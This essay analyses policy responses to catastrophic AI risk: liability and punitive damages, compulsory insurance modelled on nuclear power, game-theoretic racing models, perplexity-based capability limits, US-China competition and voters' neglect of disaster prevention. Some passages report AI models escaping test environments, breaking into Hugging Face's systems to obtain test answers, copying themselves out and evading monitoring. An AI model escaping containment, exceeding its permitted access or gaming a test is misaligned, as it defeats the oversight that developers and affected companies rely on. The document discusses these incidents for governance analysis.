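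Weil concedes that the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also accepts that companies could learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the underlying danger. To address this, Weil proposes making awards depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

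American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI developer. The punitive award in Weil's example is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above single-digit multiples would be constitutional. State courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they could not override a constitutional limit.

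A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% risk, and in this case the difference would change the damages by $1.8 billion. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and must make it before a failure has revealed anything about the system. This partly answers people who prefer regulation, but a regulator can order a safety test based on a rough sense that the risk is serious, while a court has to set a specific amount of damages.

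In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that strict liability, which Weil favours, may cost customers more than the added safety is worth. Many injured people already have health insurance, so if companies must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through higher prices. This objection applies mainly to ordinary injuries, because in a catastrophe prevention matters far more than how victims are compensated.

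### When insurers make companies safer

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy its system unless it got insurance or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself.

Insurance depends on liability, because a company that will never have to pay damages has nothing to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, uses this point to argue against relying on insurance alone. Judgment-proof companies, which cannot pay all the damages they might owe, also have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses they would never have had to pay.

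Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions they take. Suppose an insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion in the earlier example. A fair premium without precautions would be $10 billion. Spending $2 billion on precautions would reduce the premium to zero, so the company would take them. If the insurer could not check, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would save $2 billion by skipping the precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, similarly found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce it when they cannot.

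No insurer can cover $1 trillion. A $20 billion policy on top of the company's own $50 billion would raise its expected costs from $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, still far below the cost of the precautions. Insurance on this scale therefore has to work mainly through the conditions that insurers impose.

Insurers can inspect their clients, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. They can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they funded crash tests. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. Trout's paper examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

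Trout finds that insurers work harder to prevent harm when a few large clients each buy a big policy, because close inspection is worth the expense. A single insurer for a whole industry has more reason to pay for safety research, since no rival can profit from the results. Most of the best-known successes involve mutual insurers, which their policyholders own. Insurers do worse with deliberate attacks, technologies that change quickly, and harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos disease. They may also find it cheaper to prevent lawsuits than accidents, for instance by helping clients keep damaging evidence out of court.

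Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this account. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills appears to have reduced it.

Trout's proposed mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, with no exclusion for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would do little to correct the parent's optimism. Trout expects private insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers did not. A mandate that covered many companies for about $100 million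 each would achieve little, in Trout's view, because insurers would put less effort into each client and wait for losses to occur before working out what to charge.

Schwarcz and Wolff are more doubtful because of the record of cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on attacks, judged clients by questionnaire, and based most premiums on revenue and industry. Companies that improved their security often did not get lower premiums. The lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still for insurers, because experts agree even less about which safeguards work.

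Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on the scale of a company's operations, would discourage reckless expansion, and that insurers can require safeguards. If only a handful of developers had to buy insurance, insurers could afford to inspect each one closely, which would avoid one failure of cyber insurance. But the inspectors would still need to know how to recognize a safe AI developer.

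### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power is the main precedent for such a mandate. In the 1950s, American utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited operators' liability, required them to carry insurance, and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk. Since 1975, the law has also required every reactor's owner to contribute if a severe accident happens anywhere in the country. The private insurance and these contributions now total roughly $16 billion.

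The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of running a reactor, while the official estimate was once every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

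Capping liability weakens the incentive to take care. If the law limited the $50 billion company's liability to $16 billion, its expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.16 billion. Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses and relies on safety rules to prevent them. Nobody yet knows how to write such rules for AI systems of any capability, though engineers can write them for reactors. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, since liability for damage beyond some level would not make developers or insurers much more careful.

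CSIS points to another difference between nuclear power and AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one federal regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. This is a strong objection to extending nuclear-style insurance to every business that uses AI, but a weaker one to extending it to frontier developers, who are few and easy to identify. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers. The backstop would weaken developers' incentives to prevent harm, much as a liability cap does, unless the price they paid for it reflected their risk.

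### Insurance and law in late 2026

Insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied in 2026 to exclude it from their policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but only up to limits of $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost five times as much, and the company is paying it from its own funds.

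The new exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. They make less difference to catastrophic risk because, as Trout notes, ordinary policies already excluded losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Under Weil's scheme, a punitive award needs a victim with a claim, and some of the most informative near misses may not produce one. In July 2026, during a test with their safeguards switched off, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. The break-in was a warning of much worse harm, but the models touched no customer data, so there was little damage to sue over. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

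The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims prove their cases, partly by letting courts presume a causal link in some circumstances. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and published the withdrawal that October. The European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

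The EU did pass a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software and AI systems as products, so people can claim for injury or property damage from a defective system without proving that its maker was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the directive removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They do not require producers to carry insurance, so a company's assets still limit what victims can collect. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the original directive largely ineffective.

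In the United States, victims mostly rely on general state law about negligence and defective products. In 2025, senators proposed two bills that would change this in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers under federal law over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill would make developers hold insurance or capital against a catastrophe. In its 2026 report, CSIS described AI liability legislation as stalled.

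California has chosen disclosure over liability. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill centred on liability that several large AI companies opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which centres on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff support the change because incident reports can supply the data that cyber insurers lacked. But reports accumulate fastest for common failures, which insurers already find easiest to price, and insurers may learn little from them about a catastrophe that has never happened.

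## Competition: why no company or country wants to slow down alone

A company head who takes catastrophic risk seriously, and would gladly spend money to reduce it, may still press ahead for fear that a less careful rival will build advanced AI first. The Decoder reported that leaders of the main developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wrote in a joint statement in 2026 that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the tools for coordinating do not yet exist. By July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all called in writing for regulation of the most advanced models (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), but their companies kept racing to build them.

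### Two games

Economists study such situations as games, in which each player's result depends partly on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. It can still be bad for everyone, as in the stuck systems that Yudkowsky describes.

Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to be careful or rush. The table shows one company's payoffs in arbitrary units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

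| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company rushes (first game) | 8 | 3 |
| Company rushes (second game) | 5 | 3 |

In the first game, a company earns 2 more by rushing than by taking care, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by both taking care. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Promises to take care don't solve the problem, because a company that believed its rival's promise would still earn more by rushing. A penalty of more than 2 for rushing would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

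The second game allows for a catastrophe that also hurts the company that caused it, so the payoff for rushing alone falls from 8 to 5. If both companies are careful, neither now gains by rushing, so mutual caution is a Nash equilibrium. But mutual rushing is one too, because a company that is careful alone gets only 1.

Each company's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If p is the chance that the rival will be careful, the average payoff is 6p + 1(1 − p) for being careful and 5p + 3(1 − p) for rushing. Being careful is better only when p is above two-thirds. A company that puts p at 60% will therefore rush, even if both would prefer to be careful. Inspections that raised its estimate to 70% would persuade it to be careful without any penalty. A penalty of 1 for rushing, which was too small to matter in the first game, would lower the threshold to one-third.

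The game the companies are in depends partly on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will see the payoffs of the first game, while a more worried leader at a rival company sees those of the second. Inspections alone would not help these two companies, because they would show the worried company that the other was rushing, and it would then rush too. They would need either a penalty large enough to make the less worried company careful or evidence that changed its leader's mind about the danger.

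### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, extends this reasoning to several competitors. In its model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

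A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s and one of them considers cutting its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

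s = μ / (e × n)

The teams take full precautions if μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is at least e × n, the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams grows, and rises as skill matters more.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, setting μ to 2 means that skill can put one team ahead by up to twice as much as dropping all precautions could. The paper's formulas then give the following risks of disaster:

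| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because some teams learn that they have reason to gamble. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is limited to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that know nothing cannot tell that the race is close.

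The result has exceptions. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would require.

The model is a simplification in which there is one race with one winner, every team knows exactly how dangerous its shortcuts are, and no government intervenes. Real companies compete repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an informal agreement. Customers may also avoid a product that keeps failing.

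Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that too little information can also be harmful. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to pay into a common fund to avert a disaster. When players did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it and understood the stakes. So it may help to tell competitors more about the danger but less about one another's strength. For instance, an inspector could publish which abilities had proved dangerous without ranking the companies.

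### Safety policies without a shared plan

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have tried to bind themselves by publishing safety policies. Each policy names levels of capability at which the company will add safeguards or hold a model back. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks these policies work well as internal controls but do little to prepare companies for a failure that involves several of them.

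One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to make itself smarter. The policies do not settle how developers, cloud providers and governments should respond together. Each would have to guess what the others would do, or first discuss it with them during the crisis.

Mengesha attributes this gap to incentives. A company that pays for emergency planning, keeps spare capacity ready or delays a product bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Managers also have reason to keep their plans vague, since a precise trigger would take away their freedom to decide later. Some commitments are also conditional. Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them. That protects a careful company from getting the payoff of 1, but it also allows one company's breach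 to release others from their commitments.

Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Good plans could earn access to public computing power or government contracts. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

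The case for the register rests on comparisons with nuclear safety, public health and other fields, and nobody has yet tried it for AI. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out, which is why the bond matters. But the aftermath of OpenAI's July 2026 test, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, fits the diagnosis. Hugging Face had to ask for the logs and for help with defences afterwards, though OpenAI could have promised both beforehand. Although a register would not make anyone slow down, it could give a worried company better grounds for believing that its rivals would stop when the danger became clear, and that belief decides the outcome of the second game.

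### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct way out of the race. Developers would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not propose to end competition, which they credit with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

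Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Lower values are better for both measures.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without checks or penalties, their proposal is a promise. A promise does not help in the first game, and it helps in the second only if the companies already trust each other.

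Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

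A company could also easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

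Other evidence supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own scores, pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress.

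Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a simple example of cheating on such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training data and code to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues worry more about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. Progress could then jump if someone leaked the methods or a company broke the agreement. They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would provide more time and could improve with use.

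A crude measure checked by an auditor would probably do more for trust than a perfect one that each company applied to itself. But an agreement among rivals to slow down looks like a cartel, and Altman has said that a slowdown must not feel like collusion or regulatory capture, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. A government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself.

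Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which in the racing model can make things worse. OpenAI has also paused without waiting for its rivals. In September 2026, it stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account. Pachocki had written earlier that month that voluntary slowdowns should become more common until shared standards exist, as Outlook Business reported. The pause shows that a company can slow down alone despite competition, though a pause is easier to justify to investors after a security failure than before one.

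### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

For countries, the usual version of this argument is that regulation at home would let China win. US Vice President JD Vance made this argument in a May 2025 interview with columnist Ross Douthat, warning that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. By early October 2026, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and was relying at home on a voluntary accord with six technology companies.

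The strength of the argument depends on how close the race is. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia. With that capacity, the Chinese site would need about fourteen months for a training run that takes one month in Tennessee.

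Comparing two data centres is not enough to compare two countries, because Chinese developers can spread work over several sites and use better methods to make up for some missing hardware. A stolen model would close the gap much faster than new chips, so rules that force American companies to improve their security would help protect the American lead.

A large lead also weakens the case against precautions. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and takes full precautions if it is far enough ahead. OpenAI's closest rivals are other American companies, and a federal rule would bind them all. If outside testing delayed every American developer by a month, it would ease the competitive pressure among them and reduce their lead over China only slightly. The risk that China would catch up is a serious objection to a halt of several years,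 unless China stops too.

The argument also tends to leave out China's own AI rules. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public AI services that could influence opinion. Those rules deal largely with political content, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on catastrophic risk, but they show its government is willing to make AI companies wait.

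The US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios. Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

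Neither side has therefore promised anything that the other could check. *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026) describes a possible cycle in which governments that feel insecure avoid binding commitments, the resulting agreements are too weak to reassure anyone, and the insecurity continues. Reddy offers this as a diagram of plausible causes and does not measure any of them. Still, it suggests starting with a small commitment that both sides can verify, such as an incident channel in which each government reports failures that the other can confirm.

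### "Someone else would do it"

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then three of OpenAI's leaders, argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They thought even something like a global surveillance regime might fail, because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it is falling steadily and the number of developers is growing fast. If they are right, a company that drops out affects only who builds superintelligence first.

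In the racing model, whether a company joins the race usually affects how dangerous it is. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams create no risk of disaster, three create a 33% risk and five a 60% risk. Each new entrant can truthfully say that the race was already under way, but each also makes it more dangerous. A leading developer also helps others reach its level sooner, because they copy its methods and hire its staff.

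The excuse is also convenient, because it justifies exactly what a company would do if it cared only about profit. A careful developer may still sincerely believe that the world is safer if it leads, and it could be right if the alternative is a reckless rival. But a company head's word is poor evidence of motive, because someone who cared only about profit would say the same thing.

How companies and countries respond to a proposed common rule is better evidence of why they rush. A company or country that rushes only because its rivals do should want a rule that binds everyone, and should accept the inspections and penalties needed to enforce it. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, as Axios reported, and OpenAI proposed common limits in November. It would be stronger evidence if either company let an outsider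 stop its next training run while a rival's was still under way.

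## Elected officials: do voters reward prevention?

Only elected officials could make a rule that binds every frontier developer, and they need votes to stay in office. A common explanation for their slowness is that prevention wins no votes. Few people think about the flood a levee stopped, but television crews film the president promising aid when a levee fails. A politician who funds levees has to take the money from something else now, and may leave office before the levees prove useful. An official who prevented an AI catastrophe would find it even harder to claim credit, because nobody could be sure the catastrophe would have happened otherwise.

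Natural disasters are the best test of this explanation because they happen often enough for researchers to measure both the damage and the votes. Studies distinguish government spending on preparedness or prevention before a disaster from spending on relief afterwards.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties. Relief spending went mostly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness spending included flood control, earthquake planning and training for emergency crews.

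To isolate the effect of the money, Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself in other years and removed nationwide swings. They also allowed for storm damage and for how the county had voted last time. In their main estimate, disaster spending changed the vote share of the president's party by this many percentage points:

0.454 × ln(relief + 1) − 0.136 × ln(preparedness + 1)

Both kinds of spending are in dollars per person, and the logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), which is about 0.77 percentage points. Each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The effect of preparedness spending was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the same increase would have gained at most about 0.1 points within the margin of error.

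Yet preparedness spending saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so $6.7 million in extra spending saved about $49 million, or about $7.37 per dollar. Including later cycles, each dollar saved about $15, after allowing for interest and the gradual wear of things like levees. These figures are rough. The margin of error on the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The next dollar might also save less than the average one if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

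Federal spending followed the same pattern as the votes. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending one more dollar per American on preparedness would have cost $291 million and left the country about $4 billion better off.

Why voters behaved this way is less clear, and Malhotra acknowledged in Good Authority, a political science site, that the study had no direct evidence of their reasons. If voters were short-sighted, spending in the last year before an election should have had more effect than spending over three years, but the effects were about the same. Confusion about which president deserved the credit does not explain the result either, because voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters rewarded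 relief only when it was paid to individuals, not when it funded collective help such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so the study could not test whether personal payments would have made preparedness popular too.

Voters may not have noticed the spending. In the three years before the 2000 election, preparedness spending was $1.59 per person, compared with $34.50 for relief. Larger projects did not win votes either, but one unusually public programme, Project Impact, may have. In the late 1990s, it gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote was 1.9% more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. The government did not choose the communities at random, so the programme may not have caused the difference.

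### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Voters can produce this result without being ignorant or impatient. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but know less about politicians' motives than the politicians do. In the model, voters are certain that officials spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an official who spent more.

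A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of officials are honest and 20% are self-serving, and voters cannot tell them apart. Each official can back a large or a small flood-defence programme. The large one is better for the public, and every official values that benefit at 4 units. Self-serving officials can also steer contracts to their friends, which they value at another 3 units.

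Voters vote out anyone who backs the large programme, so an honest official will back it only if they value another term at less than 4 units, and a self-serving official only if they value it at less than 7. Suppose 10% of officials value another term at less than 4 units and 30% value it at less than 7. Of 1,000 officials, 800 honest and 200 self-serving, 80 honest ones and 60 self-serving ones would then back the programme.

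It is sensible for voters to replace an official who backs the large programme, because that official has only a 57% chance of being honest (80 out of 140), while a new candidate has an 80% chance. Officials who back the small programme have an 84% chance (720 out of 860), so voters do best to keep them. Voters therefore re-elect 86% of all officials, knowing that every one of them did too little. By election day the last government's spending can't be changed, so voters choose only on the basis of who should govern next.

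The trap depends on the extra gain that self-serving officials get from the large programme. If strict auditing removed that gain, both kinds of official would be equally likely to back the programme, and backing it would no longer be a sign of dishonesty. Voters would have no reason to punish officials for backing it, so honest officials could support it safely.

In a laboratory experiment described in UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Talbot Andrews and colleagues had thirty students play a game for real money in groups of five. Leaders knew what it would cost to prevent a simulated disaster and could exaggerate that cost to the other players, who decided how much to contribute. When leaders could profit from excess contributions, the others trusted them less and contributed less to prevention. Andrews suggests committing funds to specific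 projects in advance, and cites an Oklahoma mayor who embezzled about $4 million of loosely planned prevention money. The experiment was small, and although it shows that suspicion can reduce support for prevention, it doesn't show that suspicion explains how Americans vote.

Voters could be similarly suspicious of AI rules. They cannot easily tell whether a licensing law would protect the public or shield large companies from smaller rivals, and the leading developers' support for regulation may make them more wary. If the example applies here, officials could ease that suspicion with rules that offer little gain to themselves or the companies, such as tests by an independent body with a published budget.

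### What people say they want

Voters appear more supportive of prevention in surveys. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. From 1985 to 2010, preparedness received roughly 3% of what the federal government spent on the two.

Bechtel and Mannino did not find that people who had lived through a disaster favoured preparedness more than others did, whether they used people's own accounts or county records of damage and injuries. Patience mattered somewhat more, with the most patient people giving about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

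Information had a larger effect. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group allocated an average of $49.7 million to preparedness, compared with $44.4 million among people who did not see the message, a modest increase given the size of the claimed saving. When Bechtel and Mannino described a $2 million dam that would save about $20 million in a flood, more than 30% of respondents were opposed or indifferent.

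Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, make the strongest case that voters want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after concern about Covid-19 had faded. In the first survey, 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of disaster relief, and 20% would put relief first. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Before the survey mentioned either idea, 30% of respondents brought up prevention in their own words and 33% brought up relief.

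The study then tested whether these opinions might affect votes. Each respondent rated a hypothetical governor who had increased spending on prevention, one who had increased spending on relief, and two who had declined to make such increases. Respondents were told that the increases had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with only 1.5 for raising relief spending.

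This result need not contradict Healy and Malhotra's, because the two studies measured different things. Respondents in the survey had just read what the governor did and why. In a real election, many voters would never hear about the prevention spending, let alone weigh it against the rest of the governor's record. The survey also defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which gave respondents little reason to doubt that it would work. Gilens and colleagues limit the result to cases where voters can see both kinds of spending equally well.

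The same reservation applies to the evidence on corruption. Respondents did not find the risk of misspent money an especially good reason to prefer relief, which counts against the idea that distrust drives opposition to prevention. But respondents had little reason to suspect a hypothetical governor, while the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model distrust a particular politician whose motives they cannot see.

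Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes on the 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness that state legislatures put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the figure to 73%, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Still, the results make it hard to argue that voters reject prevention when they vote on it directly, rather than as one of hundreds of issues in an election for governor or Congress.

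### Do officials misread the public?

If voters support prevention, officials may be neglecting it because they misjudge what voters want. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Members of the public who saw figures for their own state thought it should spend about six times as much on both.

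Similar research in Canada found that local politicians were more supportive of long-term investment if they believed that voters looked beyond the short term. Part of the reason may be that politicians who already favour such projects want to believe that voters do too. An American experiment avoided this problem by telling a randomly chosen group of local officials that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase. Officials may therefore respond to the prospect of public attention even when the danger itself has not changed.

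Nicholas Short, who worked on *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, thinks officials should feel "emboldened" by its findings. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, he said a backlash was unlikely if prevention spending had support from both parties, was not wasteful and was clearly explained. These conditions are demanding, and AI rules in Washington have not had support from both parties.

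Officials can also be wrong about what voters want but right about how they vote. According to the surveys, a legislator who believes that the public does not care about levees is mistaken, but Healy and Malhotra's evidence supports the belief that building them will win no votes. Better polling would correct the first belief but might not change the second.

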